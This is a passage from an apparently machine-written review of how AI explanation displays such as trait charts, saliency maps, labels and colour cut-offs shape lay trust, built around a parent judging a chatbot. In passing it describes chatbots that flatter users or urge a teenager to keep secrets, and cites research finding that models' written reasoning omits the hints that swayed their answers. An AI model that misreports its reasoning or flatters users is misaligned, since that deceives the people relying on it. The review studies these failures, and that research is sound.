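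In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight multipliers were the least accurate at predicting the model's output for ordinary apartments and at pricing those apartments themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

The third experiment measured how far people moved from their own first price towards the model's estimate. Someone who says $800,000, sees an estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the visible two-input model as with the hidden eight-input one. Pricing the apartments first may have made them look at each one more carefully, which would explain why visible multipliers no longer weakened their corrections.

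Later studies complicate these findings but don't directly repeat the experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles with either a visible or a hidden model. Their average error was about 6% lower with the visible model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .09). The study tested average accuracy, which a display can improve while making people worse at catching a rare, large mistake.

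*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) makes a case for simple, visible models by comparing them with explanations added afterwards to a black box. People rated the two as similarly easy to interpret, but did much worse with the added explanations when tested. Trait charts are also added to a model that people can't otherwise inspect, so a parent's feeling that she understands a chart is weak evidence that she does.

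### Warnings and updates

In the fourth experiment, some people saw a warning in red text that two of the eight test apartments had unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people made larger corrections to the model's estimates. With the warning, seeing the multipliers made no significant difference, although the result was less clear for the stranger of the two apartments (p = .101).

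Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the multipliers overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. This is plausible, but everyone in the fourth experiment had the two-input model, which showed very few numbers. The multipliers may instead have made the high price seem justified, because people could see exactly where it came from. A warning to consider the layout would help whichever explanation is right.

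If the same thing happens with trait charts, a parent might study the wedges and overlook a reply in which the chatbot asks her son to keep a secret. A warning beside that reply could help more than another wedge. Unlike the alerts in MIT's updating chart, the apartment warning appeared only when something was unusual, and it showed people what to look at. The updating chart also had redrawn wedges and a history panel, so the MIT study can't show whether the alerts helped.

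### A summary first, with details on request

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recommend hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they didn't test this on their apartment model. Designers call this approach progressive disclosure. A trait chart could show one sentence at first, the wedges after a click, and the scores for each turn after a second click.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested two visual layouts for reasoning traces. A second language model divided each trace into phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and summarised each phase. One layout showed the phases as blocks that filled the screen, and the other arranged them along a timeline. In both, people could click through to the original text. Eighteen people, most of them from computing or engineering, used both layouts and the raw text, with a different problem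 for each.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of people's summaries (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median workload (0–100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| People who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The layouts made the traces easier to follow, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of them to the raw text. The layouts didn't improve people's judgements of the answers, but there was almost no room for improvement because the answers were easy to check. People improved most at estimating what share of a trace was checking. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with either layout, but both layouts displayed that share, so people only had to read it.

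The layouts combined summaries, colours, labels and clicking, so the study doesn't show how much progressive disclosure contributed. Progressive disclosure also introduces a new risk, because a reader who stops at the summary relies on the second model having described the trace correctly. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose a similar display with four levels, and warn that automatic grouping must not hide a contradiction behind one fluent statement. They plan to count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. They also want to test whether readings of a model's internals add anything for someone who already has the transcript.

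People may not open the extra levels. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who noticed that explanations of hard tasks were often as difficult to understand as the tasks themselves, in which case checking them saves no effort. A parent may find it quicker to read the conversation than to learn what twenty turns of trait scores mean.

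*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw persuasive explanations were less likely to outperform the AI than those who saw a neutral explanation or none.

### Colours and cut-off lines

Suppose the mother's chart gives a chatbot a sycophancy score of 0.48. What she sees depends on where the designer puts the boundaries.

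| Design | Appearance of 0.48 |
|---|---|
| Green below 0.50, red above | Green |
| Green below 0.40, red above | Red |
| Green below 0.33, amber up to 0.67, red above | Amber |
| Gradual change from green to red | Yellowish, near the middle |
| Lines at 0.30 ("typical") and 0.60 ("specialists become concerned") | Between the lines |

The first design would probably reassure her, while the second might lead her to reject the same chatbot. The first design can also make small changes look important. If rewriting the system prompt lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.48, the colour would turn from red to green. A further fall to 0.10 would be more than nine times as large, but the colour would stay green.

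People do respond to such boundaries. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge studied risk matrices, which are grids that show how likely and how serious each risk is. Colouring the cells biased people's decisions towards moving a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, so training officials or auditors in statistics may not protect them from it. The centre recommends avoiding colour in these grids when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

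People may still misunderstand the grid when the colour is removed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found in two online experiments with 2,699 people that these grids were not always better than text. Clearer axis labels helped when the steps on the scale were unequal.

Red has no dependable effect of its own. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, examined the claim that people do worse on tasks such as solving anagrams after briefly seeing red. Of 50 results from one group of experiments, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed. People probably worry about a red wedge mainly because they have learned that red means danger, and a designer who colours the "romantic" wedge red is using that meaning to pass judgement on the trait.

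A cut-off line can improve people's judgement if it marks a point that matters. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, showed 1,618 American adults imaginary blood test results on a line. Some saw only the standard range, while others also saw a mark labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The table shows their reactions to a liver result of 80, outside the standard range but well short of the mark at 160.

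| Display | Perceived urgency (1–6) | Would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range only | 4.00 | 55.8% |
| Coloured categories | 3.96 | 58.1% |
| Colour gradient | 3.56 | 48.2% |
| Standard range and second mark | 3.08 | 34.7% |

The second mark made people less worried mainly about the mild result. They found a liver result of 360 about as urgent with the mark (5.32) as without it (5.44), so the gap between their reactions to the mild and severe results grew from 1.44 points to 2.24. A good safety display should similarly widen the gap between reactions to safe and unsafe chatbots. The coloured categories did not widen the gap in this way.

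The mark also helped with a kidney test but made little difference for platelet counts. These figures are from the original article, which Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues later amended in *Correction* (2025). *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, found that visual displays of test results generally reduced unnecessary alarm about near-normal values, but not in every study.

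Doctors placed the second marks using their experience of patients, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may disagree about where the marks belong. Nobody has comparable experience with sycophancy scores. A line at 0.60 labelled "specialists become concerned" would look just as authoritative if the designer had guessed where to put it.

To place the line between colours, researchers would need to know how often chatbots with a given score turn out to be unsafe, and how bad the user considers each kind of mistake. Suppose specialists read long conversations with 100 chatbots that scored about 0.48, and judged 15 of them unsafe. A parent who considers approving an unsafe chatbot nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one should reject any chatbot with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe, so she should see 0.48 as red. A parent who considers the two mistakes equally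 bad would accept anything below 50%, so she should see the same score as green.

### Probability shown or hidden

A score of 0.48 also looks more exact than it is. If rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning produced scores that followed a bell curve around 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the rewordings would score above 0.50 and turn the first design red. Showing the range of scores would warn the mother not to rely on the colour, but nobody has tested whether parents would use it well.

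The closest evidence comes from a study of AI answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students ten difficult visual puzzles, each with an AI's answer. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Some students also saw the probability the AI gave to every option, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. A second experiment used verbal logic questions from a law-school admission test.

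| | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal questions, with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Verbal questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected 30 of 80 AI mistakes, while people shown explanations corrected 13 of 80. Each group had only 20 people, and the overall difference among the experiment's four AI displays was not statistically significant (p = .055). The two groups were also correcting different models' mistakes, because the explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from a specialised puzzle-solving network.

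"Corrected" here means choosing the right answer, so a student who rightly distrusted the AI but then chose another wrong option still counted as failing. This makes the measure partly a test of puzzle-solving, and people without AI help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. By contrast, a parent deciding whether to trust a chatbot only has to notice that something is wrong.

On the verbal questions, people who saw explanations did best. They answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 47.0% for people who saw probabilities, a significant difference. One likely reason is that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Explanations of verbal arguments may also be easier to check than verbal descriptions of shapes. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the kind of explanation together, so they can't say which mattered most.

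An explanation can also raise confidence without improving the decision. In another of their experiments, 27 students answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

Displays of uncertainty seem most useful when people can act on it. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared products using an AI search tool. When the tool coloured uncertain measurements, people were more likely to ask a follow-up question about a suspiciously small cargo space. Highlighting only the uncertain measurements, or both the certain and uncertain ones, more than doubled the accuracy of their decisions. A parent who sees an uncertain trait score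 needs a similar next step, such as a set of conversations to read.

Such cues don't always help people recognise their own mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from a language model with a disclaimer, with the uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

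The way a designer draws uncertainty can also mislead. For example, if the designer faded the "hallucinating" wedge in the 2025 MIT chart to show that its score is less reliable, a parent might think the chatbot seldom invents facts. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, found evidence that people read darker areas of a hazard map as more dangerous. In an earlier study, people underestimated wildfire risk when a map used transparency to show different levels of risk. A line marking the score's likely range would avoid this confusion, but it would give the parent another mark to interpret.

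### One answer or ten

Designers can also reveal uncertainty without numbers, by showing several answers to the same question. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one answer from GPT-4 or ten, with and without colours that marked similar passages. They found no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the system seemed. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had so few participants and they saw four different questions.

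In interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from differences between an AI's answers. One who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided the AI "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took variety in factual answers as a sign that the system was knowledgeable. Several treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy, and one would not have checked an answer that stayed the same.

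The logic puzzle shows the danger of going with the majority. The question was which of three women has an elder brother. In one set, eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who can't have one because she is the eldest in her family.

Ten replies may be useful to a parent mainly for finding the worst one. If the chatbot gives nine sensible replies to a message about self-harm and one that encourages secrecy, a display that shows only the most typical reply would hide the problem. The parent would see it only if the display showed all ten replies or highlighted the one that differed most from the others.

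## How names, metaphors and technical appearance change the judgement

After choosing the colours and cut-off lines, a designer still has to name what the chart shows. Suppose a pattern of activation is strong when a chatbot misleads someone, but also when a user asks about spies or a character in a story lies. The designer could give it any of these names.

| Name on the screen | What the mother might conclude | What the designer should have evidence for |
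|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | The chatbot is lying to my son | The pattern is strong when the chatbot misleads someone, and seldom otherwise |
| "Text about deception" | They are discussing lies | The pattern is strong whenever lying comes up, whoever is doing it |
| "Feature 4,812" | Nothing, or that the system is too complicated to question | The pattern exists |

If her son is writing an essay about Iago, the villain who deceives Othello, the first name could cause a false alarm. The second name suits the essay, but if the chatbot really were misleading him, she might assume that deception was only the topic. The number avoids both mistakes, but doesn't help her decide what to do.

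Automatic labels are often inaccurate, but people can also read too much into an accurate one. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that included a label, even an empty one. If the boy's mother read on a display that the chatbot agreed with him "because of high sycophancy", she might feel she had learned the cause. But she would know only that one score was high when the chatbot agreed. The system prompt, the boy's wording or the model's training could have produced both the score and the agreement.

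### Why people see beliefs and intentions

People explain one another's behaviour with everyday ideas such as belief, desire and intention, which psychologists call folk concepts of behaviour. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand AI systems in the same way. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car goes too fast, and a hidden bump throws it off the road and into a wall.

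A full explanation of the crash includes how the car represented the situation (a limit of 50), what caused that representation (the debris), and what affected the outcome independently of it (the bump). It also lets people compare the crash with other cases, such as what would have happened with a clean camera. People may guess at any part that is left out. Someone who heard only that "the car thought the limit was 50" might blame the software and never ask about the camera.

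A long "sycophantic" wedge leaves a similar gap, because it shows a reading but not its cause. The mother might decide that the chatbot wants to keep her son on the app, when the cause was an instruction to "be supportive". Jacovi and colleagues recommend giving people a more complete causal account and letting them change one cause at a time. For example, she could delete "be supportive" and see whether the wedge shrank.

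Their paper presents a framework for analysing explanations, which they didn't test on viewers. They cite evidence that people readily treat objects as if they had minds. In a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. In a more recent experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay, a robot's human-like speech, such as an apology, affected how much people trusted it.

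### Numbers that nobody can read

People also interpret raw numbers, which a designer might show to avoid suggesting a mind. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 American students taking an AI course with 83 Americans who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing.

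The robots differed only in how they described their actions. One gave reasons, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another just announced its moves, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. The software chose the action with the highest number, so the display showed real values from inside the system, much as a chart of raw activations would.

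Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities. The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The table compares the other two.

| Quality | People without AI training | AI students |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Announcements ranked higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to give it another chance | Announcements ranked higher | No clear difference |
| Understandability | Announcements ranked higher | Announcements ranked higher |
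| Friendliness | Announcements ranked higher | Announcements ranked higher |
| Intelligence | No clear difference | Numbers ranked higher |

People without AI training ranked the number robot last on everything except intelligence, where the three robots ranked equally. Their written comments suggest why intelligence was the exception. One participant wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent", and others associated numbers with precision. The AI students respected the numbers for a different reason. They believed they could use them to find faults, although the numbers couldn't show why the robot preferred one action to another.

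In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl use this experiment to illustrate how an explanation can mislead people even when its designer doesn't intend to. They write that the numbers increased both trust and perceived intelligence. The rankings don't support the claim about trust for people without AI training, who had less confidence in the number robot than in either of the others. The comments show that some people took obscurity as a sign of intelligence, but Ehsan and colleagues don't report how many.

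A parent who saw a screen of raw activations might therefore think the chatbot was clever but trust it no more than before. Ehsan and Riedl suggest asking viewers what-if questions to make them think before they accept an explanation. A useful question for the MIT chart would be whether "63% truthful" would change if someone reworded the system prompt.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation can also affect people when it contains almost no information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when it was the empty "because I have to make copies".

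Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people in Germany, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch despite her dislike. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

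| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1–5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Feeling of having understood how it worked (median, 1–5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo group and the group with real explanations felt they understood the algorithm about equally well. But the groups were very small, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between no salads and four about 9% of the time.

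The salad result has another problem. The placebo at that point gave no real reason for the recommendation, but it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Eiband and colleagues also deliberately chose a low-risk task, much less risky than choosing a chatbot for a distressed teenager, and left risky decisions for future research.

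Other experiments have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment in which placebo explanations increased trust when people thought a human had provided them, but not when they thought a machine had. It also reports that people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.

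*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. Those who believed an adaptive AI was supporting them expected to do better, although nobody was getting any help.

### Brain images and irrelevant neuroscience

Brain images may be the closest comparison to pictures of a chatbot's internals. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that people agreed more with a news article's conclusion when a brain image accompanied the article. The same year, Weisberg and colleagues reported that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying.

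One item in the Weisberg study was about the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, was circular. Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which does not explain why the effect happens. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), the added statement raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts.

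Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to repeat both findings and combined their results with those of the original studies. The last row of the table is calculated from the spread of ratings they published.

| | Brain image beside an article | Irrelevant neuroscience in a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments | 10, with 1,971 people | 5, with 797 people |
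| Rating | Agreement, on a 4-point scale | Satisfaction, on a 7-point scale |
| Effect (95% interval) | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.57) |
| Effect in standard deviations | About 0.1 | About 0.4 |

The images made little or no difference, while the irrelevant text had a modest effect. Michael and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are may get no more from a brain image than from an ink blot. The article's text also discussed brain scans, so most of the persuasion may have happened before anyone looked at the picture.

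Later studies support the finding that neuroscience text makes explanations more appealing. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) showed in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* that the effect didn't depend on longer explanations or technical jargon, and that any reference to the brain worked about as well. When 255 people compared good and bad explanations, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, which found a mild effect among laypeople.

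Irrelevant neuroscience doesn't always raise people's ratings of an explanation. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that it did so mainly among those with less expertise. In a separate classroom exercise, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated a good explanation of the curse of knowledge lower with the neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* reports that neuroscience is more persuasive when it agrees with what people already believe.

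### Would pictures of AI internals have the same effect?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether irrelevant details about a model's internals make an explanation of its behaviour more convincing, but there are reasons to expect some effect. "Neural network" and "neuron" sound like brain science, and AI companies often compare activations to brain activity. Väth and colleagues also cite a study covering several sciences, in which people preferred explanations that described a phenomenon in terms of smaller parts, even when this was irrelevant. Explanations that mention layers and activations describe a chatbot in this way.

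The explanation "The chatbot agrees with users because it tends to be agreeable" is circular. A company could add, "Readings from layer 20 of its neural network confirm this." If this addition has the same effect as irrelevant neuroscience, parents would find the explanation more satisfying without learning why the chatbot agrees with users or whether it also agrees with dangerous ideas.

The research on brain images is less relevant to trait charts, because the pictures in those experiments only decorated an article, while a trait chart contains the measurements people are supposed to use. The MIT charts clearly influenced people's ratings of chatbots, so designers shouldn't take the failed replications of the brain-image research as evidence that pictures are harmless.

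Finding an explanation satisfying is also different from making a decision based on it. Michael and colleagues cite several studies in which brain images had little or no independent effect on mock jurors' verdicts. In another study they cite, written evidence from brain scans led to more guilty verdicts, but it had less influence when someone questioned its validity. If people respond to AI internals the same way, the words around a chart could matter more than how technical it looks, and clearly questioning the measurement could make people more cautious.

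### "Thoughts", "emotions" and "brain scans"

Laboratories and universities have described this research to the public in terms of minds and brains. In a July 2026 interview with MIT, Pataranutaporn called the wedge chart "something like a brain scan for AI". The next sentence explained that AI does not have a human brain, but that patterns inside its neural network "can hint at how it may behave".

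Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", introduces the method that turns activations into sentences. It states that activations, "like neural activity in the human brain", encode Claude's thoughts. Anthropic's interpretability page mentions a "mental workspace" that holds "internal thoughts" missing from the model's output. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, includes an announcement which states that models "talk in words but think in numbers" and warns that the explanations aren't perfect.

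The wording about emotions is more cautious. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) says that models "sometimes act like they have emotions" and suggests that they may develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology". In the technical paper of the same name, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report finding "internal representations of emotion concepts" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

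The word "concepts" matters because a model, like a novelist, needs some concept of fear to write about a frightened child but doesn't have to be afraid. This distinction is missing from some retellings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Identifies 'Emotional Vectors' Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior* describes the paper as a study of how Claude represents and simulates 171 "human-like emotions". A plainer account from Stanford University's Luo Lab explains that the model produces "intermediate numbers" called activations, and that the researchers studied how it represents and uses concepts of emotions.

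### For and against mental language

Mental language can help people make correct predictions. If a pattern associated with fear made a chatbot more cautious, a parent could predict its behaviour better from the label "fear" than from "feature 4,812". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic's researchers think carefully limited human comparisons could help align models. The framework of Jacovi and colleagues offers some support for using mental language, because people will probably apply folk concepts whatever words a designer chooses. A display that describes the model accurately in those terms, such as "the chatbot is treating this user as an adult", may prevent worse guesses.

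Descriptions in ordinary language can also be useful. The LessWrong post reports that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with natural language autoencoders than with the comparison methods, so the descriptions must contain some real information about the model. Technical language has risks too, since some participants in the robot experiment took incomprehensible numbers as a sign of intelligence.

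The main objection to mental words is that they suggest more than the measurements establish. A sentence labelled "Claude's thoughts" comes from a model trained to describe Claude's internal states, which can invent details, but the label makes it sound like a sincere private view. A mother who read "I want to help this boy talk to his parents" under that label might find it more reassuring than the same sentence in a reply, because people expect private thoughts to be honest.

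Comparing a trait chart to a brain scan creates a similar problem, because many people associate brain scans with hospitals, where specialists interpret them using established medical knowledge. No comparable body of knowledge exists for trait charts. People may also overestimate what brain scans can do. *Empirical neuroenchantment* describes this tendency as widespread, although at the time the technology could decode only basic perceptions, not complex thoughts.

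Huang, Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that saying a model "believes" or "wants" something encourages people to mistake statistical structure for intention. They recommend describing models in terms of algorithms and computation instead, but acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether this helps.

Designers could reasonably limit mental words to cases where tests support the prediction most people would draw from them. "The chatbot is treating this user as an adult" meets that standard if changing the age reading changes the replies in the expected way. "The chatbot wants to keep him talking" would need evidence that it pursues longer conversations across many situations, including ones where ending the chat would be more helpful. Without such evidence, the designer could report only the behaviour, such as "In tests, this chatbot asked another question after 8 of 10 goodbyes."

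### How to test a name

Researchers could test these choices by showing parents the same safe and unsafe chatbots with the same scores and changing only the words. One group might see the label "deception", another "text about deception", and a third "feature 4,812". Half of each group could also see a sentence comparing the display to a brain scan. After deciding which chatbots to approve, parents would explain what they thought a high score meant, so researchers could count how many mentioned lying, wanting or feeling.

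Suppose parents who saw "deception" approved 50% of the safe chatbots and 20% of the unsafe ones, while those who saw "text about deception" approved 70% and 36%. The parents who saw "deception" would have approved fewer unsafe chatbots only because they were stricter with all of them. They would have been no better at telling safe chatbots from unsafe ones, since d′, which measures that ability, would be about 0.84 for them and 0.88 for the other group.

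## Whether people notice when an explanation is wrong

A display can have sensible labels and still misrepresent what the model did. Suppose the boy shows a chatbot his history essay and says he is proud of it. The chatbot calls the essay excellent, and a panel shades the phrases that supposedly led to the praise, such as "primary sources" and "in conclusion". But the chatbot would have criticised the same essay if he hadn't mentioned his pride. The shading looks reasonable because a teacher might have marked the same phrases, but it gives the wrong reason for the praise.

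Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or display reflects what the model computed. It is separate from whether the model's answer is right. The mother can't judge faithfulness by looking at the panel, because she has nothing to compare the shading with. To check, she would have to delete the remark about pride, submit the essay again and see whether the verdict changed.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, added hints to questions and ran over 9,000 tests on 11 leading models. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the hints, although their replies did when Mehta asked directly. The models followed hints about the user's preferences most often and reported those hints least. Requiring the models to report hints worked, but they also reported hints that didn't exist, and their answers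 became less accurate.

### A test that some saliency maps failed

A saliency map shades the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output, such as words in an essay or pixels in a photograph. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For example, a tiny model might read two pixels and calculate

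score = 3 × pixel 1 + 0.5 × pixel 2

The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the map shades the first six times as strongly. If someone replaced those values with random numbers, the map should change.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so that the models could only memorise the answers. Maps based on the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with learned ones.

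Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, software that traces outlines in a photograph without using an AI model. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", so a viewer would have no reason to doubt it. With a third method, integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several layers had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

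Later work weakened the case against individual methods by showing that test results depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Passing does not show that a map is correct, because a map can change with the model's weights and still shade the wrong things.

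A trait chart could fail in the same way. If its designer had used the shuffled-label vectors described earlier, the wedges would be meaningless but look just as tidy to the mother.

### Can people spot a faulty model?

A spurious cue is something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. For instance, a model might learn to diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray and then fail at hospitals that use different tags. A faithful saliency map would highlight the tag, which might alert a viewer to the problem.

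In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's answers and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model relied on the background instead of the dog. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

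The researchers conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. This seems a little harsh, because with two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. But everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed to this difference. When a model had other faults, such as mislabelled training images, people rejected it mainly because it named the wrong breed.

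*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study that added a group without explanations. In it, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, and the researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Besides saliency maps, the study tested lists of the most influential training images and concept scores, which show how strongly a named concept affects the classifier's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

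| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores did so with one. Adebayo and colleagues infer that people need to know about a cue in advance, and that even then most explanations don't help them. However, the warning lowered the concept-score group's ratings of both the sound and the faulty model by a point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made these people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

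Concept scores also depend on someone having listed the right concept. When the researchers left the spurious cue off the list, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same for sound and faulty models. Trait charts have the same limitation. Saliency maps can also produce false alarms, because they often shaded the suspicious tag even when the model ignored it.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports slightly more encouraging results. People predicted a classifier's output significantly more accurately when they saw saliency maps, though they were right only 60.7% of the time. The maps didn't make them more confident, so they didn't create a false sense of understanding.

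### Comparing a map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose an account of how people interpret saliency maps. People start by assuming that the AI will classify a picture as they would. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and lean towards the answer that fits best. In the theory, the fit falls exponentially as the two maps become less alike, and the viewer's new belief is

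belief in an answer = (earlier belief × fit) ÷ (sum of the same product over all the answers)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance the AI labelled a photograph "toaster" and a 30% chance it chose "quill". If the map fits her idea of a "quill" map seven times as well as her idea of a "toaster" map, her belief in "quill" rises to 0.3 × 7 / (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 1), or 75%.

The researchers tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. Forty-one people predicted the AI's labels without maps, and another 46 did so with maps. Other participants outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without maps, people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time, presumably because they themselves found the pictures easy.

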